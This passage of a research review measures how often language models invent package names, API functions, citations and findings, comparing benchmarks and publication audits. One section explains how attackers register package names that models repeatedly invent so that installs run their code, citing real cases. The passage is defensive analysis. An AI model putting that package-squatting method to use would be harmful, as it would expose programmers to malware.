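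The lack of progress is less certain than the similar percentages suggest. Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, whereas most of the names in the 2024 study came from asking the models which packages they needed. The prompts had been public since January 2025 and may have been in the newer models' training data, which would lower their rates of invented packages. Stronger models than the five tested were available, and none of the five could look up a package before answering.

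The gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least among the best models. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, had a rate of 4.80%, within the range of the commercial ones. Small models that people run on their own computers may still be worse. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with 300 handwritten prompts, and the detector still flagged at least one package after a retry on 28.7% of them. About a third of the prompts were designed to provoke inventions, and the figure was between 0% and 10% on several kinds of routine task.

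Their detector also overstates the problem. Half of the names it flagged were registered on PyPI, and it flagged them because details such as the number of maintainers looked suspicious. Some appeared to be poor imitations of well-known projects, but one was *taskgraph*, the name of a real Mozilla project.

Some of the earlier patterns have reversed. In 2024 models invented more JavaScript packages than Python ones, but all five models in Churilov's study invented more Python packages. Smaller models had also tended to do worse than larger ones in the same family, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The type of request matters too. *Refusing the Impossible* found that models given false-premise requests invented material on 94% of prompts about JavaScript packages and 63% of prompts about Python packages. Only twelve of these prompts were about JavaScript, but the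 result suggests that neither language is safer in general.

Spracklen and colleagues found that models invented more packages when prompted about topics popular in 2023 than about topics popular before then. They attributed this partly to the models' training having ended too early. But all five of Churilov's models also did worse on the 2023 topics, in both sets of prompts, although those topics were no longer new by 2026. A more likely reason is that programmers have written less about packages that became popular later. The prompts do not completely separate the two explanations, since the later topics may also be harder.

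### How an invented name becomes a security risk

An invented package is often only a nuisance, because the installation fails. But an attacker can easily register the name, since neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. Installing the package can then run the attacker's code on the user's machine.

An attacker gains little from a package name that a model invents only once. But if the model invents the same name whenever someone asks a common question, an attacker can find it by asking ordinary questions, register it, and potentially reach many programmers. Checking that the package exists then gives no protection.

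A name is even more useful if several models invent it. In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one model. Churilov found 104 names that all five models he tested invented, and just over half of them were one character away from a registered package. These shared names seem closer to real package names than most of the 2024 names were.

Researchers have shown that people and software act on invented names. According to the security company Aikido, the researcher Bar Lanyado registered a harmless package called *huggingface-cli*, a name that models had invented. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. In January 2026, Aikido's own researcher, Charlie Eriksen, registered *react-codeshift*, apparently a blend of two real packages, *jscodeshift* and *react-codemod*.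 The name had already spread without anyone planting it, and AI agents were trying to run the package.

Churilov's models invented 2,282 distinct package names. About six months later, 25 of them had been registered, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. His evidence does not connect any of these packages to a victim, and a malicious registrant could have chosen an invented name by coincidence.

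Churilov's list of invented package names common to all the models was accidentally online for six months, which let him test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. About 1% of the listed names were registered, the same share as for names he had never published. The groups were small, so this result rules out only a large effect.

### Functions and rarely used interfaces

A registry lookup can't detect an invented function in a real package. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) measured errors in function calls using 622 Python tasks, each of which required one particular function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. These functions form an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. An answer counted as valid if it called the right function with inputs that the function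 accepts.

They also counted how often each function appeared in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code used to train models. They called functions with more than 100 appearances common and those with ten or fewer rare. The table gives each model's HumanEval score and its share of valid calls.

| Model | HumanEval | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.20% | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |
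| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 52.45% | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 44.15% | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% |
| CodeGemma-2B | 27.28% | 79.51% | 26.67% | 4.49% |

GPT-4o made invalid calls about ten times as often for rare functions as for common ones. The table also shows that HumanEval scores, which Krishna and colleagues found to be related to package invention, are less useful for predicting invalid calls to rare functions. GPT-4o scores almost 38 points higher than DeepSeekCoder-33B on HumanEval but leads by less than 4 points on rare functions, so general programming skill helps little when a model has hardly seen the function it needs.

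Some of the invalid calls used a real function with the wrong inputs, or the wrong real function, so not all of them were fabrications. Rarity also overlaps with newness, because recently released functions have had little time to appear in public code. Still, the decline is steep and occurs in every model tested, so this is the clearest evidence that software errors concentrate in material that is rare in training data. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date.

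Documentation helped when it covered the right function. Adding the correct function's name and list of inputs to every prompt raised the share of valid calls by StarCoder2-3B, a small model, from 41.8% to 86.8%. When a search for documentation found the correct entry only half the time, the model's results on common functions fell from 84.4% to 67.3%, because irrelevant documents caused errors on calls it could already write correctly.

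Private code is an extreme case of rare code, because a model trained on public data has never seen it. Michael Pradel, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Communications of the ACM that the chance of hallucination is "much, much bigger" for companies that work on such code. This is an expert opinion, not a measurement, but it fits the results on cloud functions.

Models may fabricate less often when asked about a nonexistent function than about a nonexistent package. In *Refusing the Impossible*, they invented material on 33% of prompts about nonexistent Java functions, well below the rates for packages in any language. The five largest models did so on 15%. The comparison mixes languages, so it can't show that models fabricate less about functions in general.

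Other studies show which details models get wrong, though not how often this happens in everyday use. *XREPOTEST* (2026) had models write tests for existing software projects and sorted their invented or misused interfaces by type. In most languages, fewer than 10% of these errors came from calling a real function with the wrong inputs, although the share was 21% to 33% in Julia. More often, models used a library or function that did not exist. Showing them more of the project sometimes only changed the type of error, as in Go, where errors shifted from invented packages to invented functions.

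*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Zhuo and colleagues identified 3,892 misused functions and 2,560 misused parameters (the inputs a function accepts) in Python and Java code written by models. These counts don't show how often such errors occur.

On the 15 questions in *RubberDuckBench* (2026), models included false details about a project or library in an average of 58.3% of their answers. Several of the models with lower rates lost most of their marks for leaving information out. A low rate of false details can come from saying less, as with the legal tools that gave incomplete answers.

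### Version numbers and physical specifications

A model can fabricate a version number, or it can give a real one that is out of date. *YUL* (2026) presents a tool that blocks outdated versions before a coding agent adds them to a project. A registry lookup will confirm that an outdated version exists, but using that version can leave a program with security flaws that a later one has fixed.

Component data sheets, engineering standards and building codes also depend on exact details, such as a maximum voltage, a clause number or the minimum width of a stair. The rates for software don't directly apply to them. Many standards are sold rather than published freely, so their text may be scarce in training data. If so, and if the results on cloud functions apply more widely, models would make more errors on standards than on popular code. But common values also appear in textbooks and manuals,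 so models may know those well.

A fair test has to compare each answer with the correct edition of the document and record whether the model invented a value or took a real one from another component or an older edition. Specification errors may also be harder to notice, because a missing package stops an installation, but an engineer can copy a wrong voltage rating into a design without getting an error message.

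## How often do models invent references and empirical findings?

Scholarly references are easier to check than voltage ratings because public databases list most published papers. Some researchers ask models for references and look them up. Others search published papers for nonexistent references, which measures what authors, moderators and reviewers let through. Models asked for references often invent a fifth or more of them, while the highest estimate for published biomedical papers is about one in 400.

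### What models do when asked for references

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 subjects, from e-cigarettes to Stonehenge. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 13 models released between late 2024 and September 2025. Each prompt asked for 10, 20 or 30 references in one of 40 fields of computer science. They counted a reference as invalid if neither the databases nor a web search returned a title at least 90% similar to the one given. Half of the 331,809 references were invalid by this measure, with rates ranging from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. They checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and confirmed 392.

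These prompts required a fixed number of references, so a model that knew five suitable papers still had to supply at least ten. Xu and colleagues present the rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate for everyday use. Letting the models search online and reason step by step did not consistently lower the rates, though search should help a model that uses it well.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) compared 69,557 references from ten models with the records in three databases. Naser scored each reference out of 100, with the title counting for 60 points and the authors and year for 20 each. The main results count any score below 80 as hallucinated, and a second set lowers the cut-off to 65. The table gives the share of references that scored below each cut-off for five of the models.

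| Model | Below 80 | Below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Across all ten models, 42% of references fail at the strict cut-off and 17% at the lenient one. The lenient figure is much closer to the rate of fabrication. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it classified 71 as real. Most references counted as hallucinated in the main results therefore cite real papers but get some details wrong.

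The choice of task matters as much as the cut-off. Llama 4 Maverick failed on 46% of references in Xu and colleagues' test, more than at either of Naser's cut-offs. GPT-5 failed on 51% in Xu and colleagues' test, while the smaller GPT-5-mini failed on only about a tenth in Naser's. GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many references as most of the other models. It may have stopped when it could not recall any more papers, which the fixed quotas would not have allowed.

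Newer models are not always better. At the strict cut-off, OpenAI's rate fell from 45% for GPT-4o-mini to 11% for GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic's rose from 49% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% for Haiku 4.5. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, so current rates could be much lower.

Naser also asked the models the same questions without requesting references, and none of the models supplied any. He concludes that prompts induce the hallucination, but the result shows only that these models rarely volunteer formal references. A researcher who wants a literature review has to ask for references.

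### Less-studied topics and recent papers

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested whether a model invents more citations when less research exists on a topic. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders. Depression has a vast literature, binge eating disorder has a moderate one, and body dysmorphic disorder (a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance) has a small one. For each disorder they requested a general review and a specialised one on digital treatments.

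They searched for all 176 references by hand and classed one as fabricated if no real publication closely matched its title and authors. A reference to a real paper with the wrong page numbers therefore counted as real. By this measure, GPT-4o fabricated 35 references, or 20%.

| Disorder | Invented, general review | Invented, specialised review |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 |
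| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 |

The combined rate was 6% for depression and 28% to 29% for the other two disorders. The effect of a narrower request is less clear, since it raised the rate for binge eating disorder but not for body dysmorphic disorder. Each combination of disorder and request type was also tested with only one review, so a single unusually bad review could account for the whole result. The statistical tests also treat references from the same review as independent.

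GPT-4o also made more mistakes when citing real papers on the less-studied topics. Of its real references on depression, 64% had no errors, compared with 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

Niimi's *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) examined individual papers instead of topics. GPT-4.1 produced 100 references across 20 fields of computer science, and the details it gave were more accurate for papers with more citations. Above about 1,000 citations, they matched the real ones almost word for word. Citation counts only approximate how often a paper appears in training data, but the pattern resembles the results for prominent court cases and common cloud functions.

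Comparisons between academic fields are harder to interpret. At Naser's strict cut-off, the failure rate was 27% in artificial intelligence and language processing, 39% in biomedicine, 42% in climate science and 50% in structural engineering. Naser attributes this ranking to how much of each field's literature is freely available online for training. That is plausible, but Naser did not measure the training data, and the databases may cover engineering less well.

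Models don't consistently invent more references in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Structural engineering fits that pattern, but biomedicine is an exception. Xu and colleagues found an even wider range within computer science, where the average rate ran from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries, the study of online collections, where a wrong reference is unlikely to hurt anyone.

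Models do worse at citing recent papers than older ones. Xu and colleagues found that 28% of the references that models dated to 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated to 2025. Many 2025 papers appeared too late for the models' training, and others had little time to gather citations. All ten of Naser's models also did worse when asked for recent work than for foundational work. Naser gives the rates as 74% for recent work and 55% for foundational work, but both are well above the overall rate of 42%, so they can't cover all the references. The direction of the difference is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

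*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested references on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. GPT invented 27% of its references and Grok 50%, including nonexistent randomised trials and guideline updates. Without a matching test on a common specialty, it is unclear how much of this is due to the narrowness of the subject.

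### Whether models recognise invented references

Invented references change from one answer to the next more than many invented package names do. References that a model gave in at least two of Naser's three runs matched a real paper 89% of the time, compared with 29% for those that appeared only once. Some of the unmatched references were also real, because these figures use the strict cut-off. Even so, asking again is a better way to detect an invented reference than an invented software package.

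In Xu and colleagues' test, models could not reliably identify invalid references when asked directly. The researchers gave each of the 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers to classify. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Baidu's ERNIE scored highest, at 56%, but it called nearly every reference invalid.

The below-chance result is odd because, if every answer was a clear "valid" or "invalid", the models approved invalid references more often than valid ones. The invalid references may have been unusually convincing, since they had already got past authors and reviewers, or the scoring may have counted unusable answers as wrong. Either way, these models did much worse than the models that judged their own package names.

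### How a model builds a reference from real parts

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 nonexistent references that GPTZero, an AI-detection company, had found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a major AI research conference. Three to five reviewers had read each paper.

One of these references credits nine power engineers with "A benchmark model for power system stability controls". The nine published a paper together in 2020, but the reference gets its title, volume, issue and page numbers wrong. Another reference has the real title of a paper on testing language models, but it omits two of the authors, adds someone who did not write the paper, and gives the wrong conference and year. A reader who recognises the names or the title may not check the other details.

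A reference can also include a working link to the wrong paper. Ansari identified this problem in a third of the references, usually alongside other errors. Linardon and colleagues found it in GPT-4o's direct output. Of the 33 nonexistent references with a digital object identifier (DOI), a code that links permanently to a publication, 21 led to real but unrelated articles. Readers therefore need to check that the title and authors match, not just that the link works. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which models citing real papers got titles right most often and DOIs least often.

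Ansari coded 66 of the references as total fabrications, which should have nothing in common with any real work, but the examples still contain real parts. One attributes an invented article on virtual avatars to "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real engineering journal. Others place invented papers at real conferences and use the field's technical vocabulary. As with case citations, the model invents the combination of parts.

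Naser's results seem to contradict Ansari's, in large part because the references were selected differently. Naser kept every reference that failed to match closely, whereas GPTZero's staff had already removed those they thought might be real. Of the references that failed Naser's strict cut-off, 58% were probably real papers and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. Ansari was also the only coder, and the boundaries between the categories are loose.

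One false reference in Ansari's set had appeared earlier in the first version of another preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari infers that a model learned the reference from that preprint and repeated it. But a person could have copied it, or models used to write both papers could have made the same mistake.

### Invented references in published papers

Authors decide which references are published, and many don't check them. In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of the reviewers said they did not examine references thoroughly. The respondents were volunteers, so these percentages may not be typical.

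Papers contained nonexistent references before ChatGPT existed. Xu and colleagues describe one such paper, a 2022 security paper that cites "Heimdallr" as a 2021 conference paper, although it is missing from that conference's proceedings. They also found 16 papers that give the same wrong title for a well-known 2020 paper on image recognition, which suggests that people copy references from one another.

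Zhao and colleagues' audit corrects for this background by counting only the unmatched titles above the rate seen before language models. It covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three preprint servers, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. The excess began to rise sharply in mid-2024 and was still rising in late 2025, when their data end. They put the excess for 2025 at 146,932 unmatched titles and call that figure conservative.

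Any other change that made titles harder to match would also raise this estimate. But the excess was larger in papers whose prose looked AI-written, which is hard to explain by changes in the databases. Across arXiv subfields, the excess also rose with estimated AI use, which accounted for about a fifth of the variation between subfields (a correlation of 0.44). This is evidence that the frequency of invented references depends partly on how much people use AI, whatever the stakes in the field.

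Most affected papers had only a few unmatched references. Rates were higher among authors working alone or in small teams. Authors who cited nonexistent work had published less before 2023 than comparable authors, though this gap had largely closed by 2025. The names in these references were less likely to belong to real researchers. The real researchers named tended to be prominent and were men more often than expected. Similarly, models credited a few famous Supreme Court justices too often.

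Moderation and peer review caught only some of the nonexistent references. Submissions that arXiv rejected had higher rates of them than those it accepted, yet most nonexistent references got past its moderators. In PubMed Central, rates were clearly lower in the most influential tenth of journals and clearly higher in the least influential tenth. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% of references and did not fall steadily as influence rose.

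Topaz and colleagues' audit in *The Lancet* found a far smaller total for PubMed Central alone. *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (Practical Neurology, 2026) reports that the audit found 4,046 fabricated references across 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

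The increase started in mid-2024, as in Zhao and colleagues' data. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* explains that papers usually take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, so text written with the first popular chatbots would have reached the archive late. Topaz and colleagues could not establish the cause. They found signs of paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers for sale. One sign was that two authors' eleven papers in one surgical journal contained 15 fabricated references.

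### Why the two audits disagree

Timing explains only a small part of the gap. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central in August 2025 was 0.27%, still about 20 times higher.

The teams probably differed most in which references they checked. Topaz and colleagues started with 125.6 million references but kept only the 97.1 million with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each paper it lists. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) puts the excluded share at 23%. An invented paper has no number of its own, so a reference to it could enter the audit only if a model, an author or a publisher's software had attached another paper's number. The filter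 would therefore remove many of the references the audit was meant to find.

This exclusion could explain the whole gap. If 0.27% of all references were invented, but only 0.013% of those with an identifier, then about 1.1% of the excluded references would have to be invented. That rate is plausible, since invented papers should be more common among references without an identifier, but nobody has measured it, and the two teams' samples differ in other ways.

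A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* raised the same objection. The reader pointed to a 2025 article in a materials science journal outside PubMed that appeared to have at least nine invented references, including one credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The reader claimed to have found more than 300 other suspicious articles by searching for references that pair those two names. The search was informal, but it illustrates a gap in the *Lancet* audit, which could not cover journals outside PubMed.

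Topaz and colleagues tested how often the references they labelled as fabricated really were, but not how many fabrications they missed, so their count of 4,046 is best read as a minimum. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that their letter gave too little detail about its AI-assisted method, which the team had validated on 500 records.

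Xu and colleagues searched 2.2 million references in papers from eight AI and security conferences, and 16 assistants spent about a month manually reviewing the 2,530 that failed to match. They confirmed 739 as invalid: 603 could not be traced, and the rest had wrong details. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025.

To see what the software had missed, the researchers checked 400 references that it had passed and found none invalid. But if 0.27% of all the references it passed were invented, a sample of 400 would contain none of them about a third of the time. The check rules out a very large number of missed fabrications, but the software could still have missed enough to raise the total severalfold.

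The counts also give every reference equal weight. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, objected that the *Lancet* audit did not separate references that support a paper's conclusions from incidental ones. In one urology paper, 18 of 30 references were invented, but 91% of the affected papers had only one or two.

Review articles had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers. This is worrying because clinical guidelines often rely on reviews, but it doesn't show that models invent more when patients are at risk. Reviews usually cite more papers, so if the comparison is per paper, their longer reference lists could explain much of the difference. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of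 the affected papers at the time of the audit.

### Official reports and invented findings

Invented references also appear in documents that governments buy or publish. Ansari reports that Deloitte Australia refunded A$98,000 after invented references were found in a government report it had produced. A client may base a decision on such a report, even though it has no journal reviewers who might have checked the sources. This single case does not show how common such failures are.

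The American government's *Make America Healthy Again* report also contained invented references, which people noticed only after publication, and Retraction Watch found at least 14 in a World Bank paper on obesity. Even journal editors can miss them. In an editorial co-written by the editors of a higher education journal, at least nine of the 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch, whose *‘Give this paper a good review’* links to its account of the editorial.

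Database searches don't catch invented findings attributed to real papers. Zhao and colleagues and Hosseini consider inaccurate use of real sources a bigger problem than invented references. The audits above can't confirm this because they check whether a paper exists, not what it found. Fan and colleagues' benchmark counts the two kinds of failure separately.

Two studies on invented references contain different descriptions of work by Mugaanyi and colleagues. Linardon and colleagues describe an experiment that compared GPT-3.5's references in the natural sciences and the humanities. Naser writes that Mugaanyi and colleagues checked 3,451 references from four models and found hallucination rates above 80% for prompts about lower-income countries. Unless the group ran two such experiments, one of these descriptions attributes a finding to a paper that does not contain it.

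People also make such errors without AI. Linardon and colleagues report in their abstract that 59% of the real references on body dysmorphic disorder were accurate, but their results give 29%. Retraction Watch printed the *Lancet* total as 4,406 instead of 4,046. A rate of invented findings would therefore need a human baseline, like the one Zhao and colleagues' estimate has for references. Establishing one would mean reading the cited papers.

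## Is fabrication really concentrated in high-stakes fields?

The studies of law, software and references can't show which field fabrication is worst in, because they didn't test the same models on comparable questions. Two benchmarks come close to doing this, and neither shows that models fabricate more when the stakes are higher. But both mostly cover fields where mistakes have serious consequences, so they include few low-stakes questions for comparison.

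### Four fields in one benchmark

*HALLUHARD*, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in coding. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' test of research tools, and a model wrote 50 more from past California bar exams. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, and the medical ones from clinical guidelines. The coding questions cover Python, Scala, R and Elixir.

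After each opening question, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so every conversation contains three answers. In law, research and medicine, the tested model's prompts include an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of these fields and sampled up to five claims from each answer, for at most 1,500 claims per model and field. In coding, they scored all 600 answers.

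The judge is GPT-5-mini with web search. It takes a claim and its citation, searches for the source in up to five rounds, and downloads the full text where it can, including PDFs. It then checks separately for a reference failure and a content-grounding failure. Partial support counts as a content-grounding failure. A claim with either failure counts as a hallucination.

Two postgraduate students independently checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the content decisions. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions. In law, a reviewer looked at the judge's decisions on 100 claims and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content. Seeing the judge's decisions first may have raised these figures.

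The table gives hallucination rates for some of the models, as a percentage of claims in the first three fields and of answers in coding.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
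| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |

Without web search, all 15 models had rates at least 18 percentage points lower in law than in research or medicine. Search lowered Opus 4.5's rate by 54 points in research but by only 12 in law, which left law as its worst field. GPT-5.2's rate with search was still lower in law than in research or medicine, but the gap between law and medicine shrank from about 40 points to 13.

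### Why the scores do not rank the fields

The legal questions may have been easier to answer with a sound citation. One is whether a witness may repeat what a mechanic said the night before an alleged assault, which depends on a standard rule of evidence. Explaining how protein kinase inhibitors treat cancer, including their mechanism, targets and examples, as one medical question requires, takes many more specific claims, each with its own source. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

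The judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole gap between law and research. It disagreed with people on about 12% of content decisions in research and 14% in law. Even if every disagreement widened the gap, together they would account for about 26 points of GPT-5.2's 42-point gap. But both checks were small, and neither measured the judge's accuracy in medicine.

The rates also depend on the length of the conversation. In law, research and medicine, models hallucinated more in later answers, partly because they repeated their own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first research answer appeared again later. In coding, the rate fell as the conversation went on, because users moved from broad requests to narrow ones such as fixing a single function. Coding would probably look even better in a benchmark with ten answers per conversation.

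If the judge had scored whole answers in law, as it did in coding, GPT-5.2's failure rate in law would have been much higher. At a failure rate of 33.5% per legal claim, an answer with five claims would have an 87% chance of containing at least one failure if failures were independent. Only 32.2% of its coding answers contained one. Failures probably cluster, so the true figure for legal answers would be below 87%. The judge also checked coding answers more narrowly, looking only for invented packages, faulty installation instructions and misused functions.

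Most of the failures in the benchmark were not invented sources. Fan and colleagues report that in research, without search, 28.1% of GPT-5.2's claims had a reference failure and 73.8% had a content-grounding failure. With search, these rates fell to 6.4% and 51.6%. Opus 4.5's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% with search, and its content-grounding failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5%.

Under the judge's instructions for law, a claim with a failed reference also fails on content. If the same rule applied in research, subtracting the reference failure rate from the content failure rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source for something it does not fully support. For GPT-5.2 this share was about 46% without search and 45% with it. For Opus 4.5 it fell from 45% to 23%. Search removed most of the reference failures in both models but substantially reduced the misuse of real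 sources only in Opus. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because Claude models cited more encyclopedias, while GPT models more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results.

A content-grounding failure can be an invented finding or an otherwise fair paraphrase that adds a detail missing from the source. In one case, the judge rejected a claim about a book on learning because the claim included sample questions for teachers that did not appear in the book. The headline rates therefore combine fabrication with milder faults, and the proportions may differ between fields.

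The coding results are more useful for comparison, because a mistake in one programming language is about as serious as the same mistake in another. GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of its Python answers but 62.0% of its Elixir answers and 63.3% of its Scala answers. Nearly every model had its lowest rate in Python out of the four languages. Far more public code is written in Python than in Elixir or Scala, so the amount of training data is a more likely cause of the gap than the stakes. The differences were smaller for the strongest models, with Opus 4.5's rate ranging from 20.0% in Python to 30.0% in R.

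### A controlled test with short questions

Fan and colleagues separately tested whether the field matters when the type of question stays the same. They wrote 350 short questions on the arts, geography, history, research and science. In the arts and research, half the questions were about real but little-known items, such as works by minor artists shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The other half were about artworks and papers that do not exist. Both halves used the same templates, such as "In what year was the paper published?"

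Fan and colleagues found no sign that hallucination depended on the field. The type of item mattered more. Models often gave wrong answers about little-known artworks and papers, but more often declined to answer questions about nonexistent ones.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of the claim, because an invented paper can mislead other researchers, while a wrong date for an obscure painting harms few people. But the test left out law, medicine and coding, where the concern is greatest, and each group had only 50 questions. If a model tended to get half the questions wrong in two groups, chance alone could make its scores differ by up to about 20 points. The test is therefore evidence against a very large difference between fields, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

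The finding about nonexistent items doesn't hold for every kind of invented name. Sixteen of 17 models invented material about the nonexistent package *dotenv-vault-lite*, and GPT-4 accepted most of the false dissents that Dahl and colleagues asked about. One of the 350 questions is about the height of "Mount Everbriar" in the "Alpine Foothills". Models may be better at recognising an invented mountain than an invented package whose name follows a familiar pattern, because they have learned the names of most real mountains.

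### Exact facts in six fields

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests exact recall with 6,000 questions in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so an answer of 28.0 is wrong. The models have no search tools and are instructed in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

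Another model grades each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The benchmark has three main scores:

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator excludes correct answers. A model that is right on 60% of questions and has a hallucination rate of 50% gets half of the remaining 40% wrong, or 20% of all questions. Its index is 60 minus 20, or 40.

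A weaker model that gets 20% of questions right and has a hallucination rate of 25% gets another 20% wrong, since a quarter of the remaining 80% is 20%. Its index is zero. Its hallucination rate is half the stronger model's, but if neither model gives partial answers, half of its attempted answers are wrong, compared with a quarter of the stronger model's.

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, present the results by field in a coloured chart. They scale the colours separately for each field, so green marks the highest score any model achieved in that field and red marks the lowest. If the top scores were 60 in law and 20 in health, both would appear in the same green. The chart can help a law firm choose between models, but it can't show whether models are safer to use in law than in health.

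Even the unscaled scores would not settle this, because the designers tried the questions on models from many companies and used the results to make the final set hard enough. Suppose models know 90% of the candidate facts in one field and 60% in another. If the designers discard most of the questions that models answer easily, the two fields can end up with similar scores. The rules for writing questions also differed between fields. In most fields, Jackson and colleagues removed questions that depended on a particular source, but in law they allowed questions about specific sections and provisions, the kind of detail that models might be expected to invent.

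The chart does show that models have different strengths. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A model's overall score is therefore a poor guide to its reliability in a particular field.

Models have improved greatly since launch, when the highest index was 4.8 and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. By 5 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on that date, 1%, presumably because it declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

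In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page for 1 November lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54 (the index is now called the net score). Claude Opus 5.5 has 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46.

Fable 5.1 is the most accurate of the models, at 68%. Subtracting its net score from its accuracy shows that it was wrong on about 22% of all questions, or roughly two-thirds of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which, combined with its net score, implies that it was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on fewer than 5%. Someone who can't check the answers would be safer with Carbon, although Fable answers more questions correctly.

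### Whether confidence is less reliable in those fields

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compared how well models' confidence warns of wrong answers in different fields. It gave 33 models 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge. Each model answered and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

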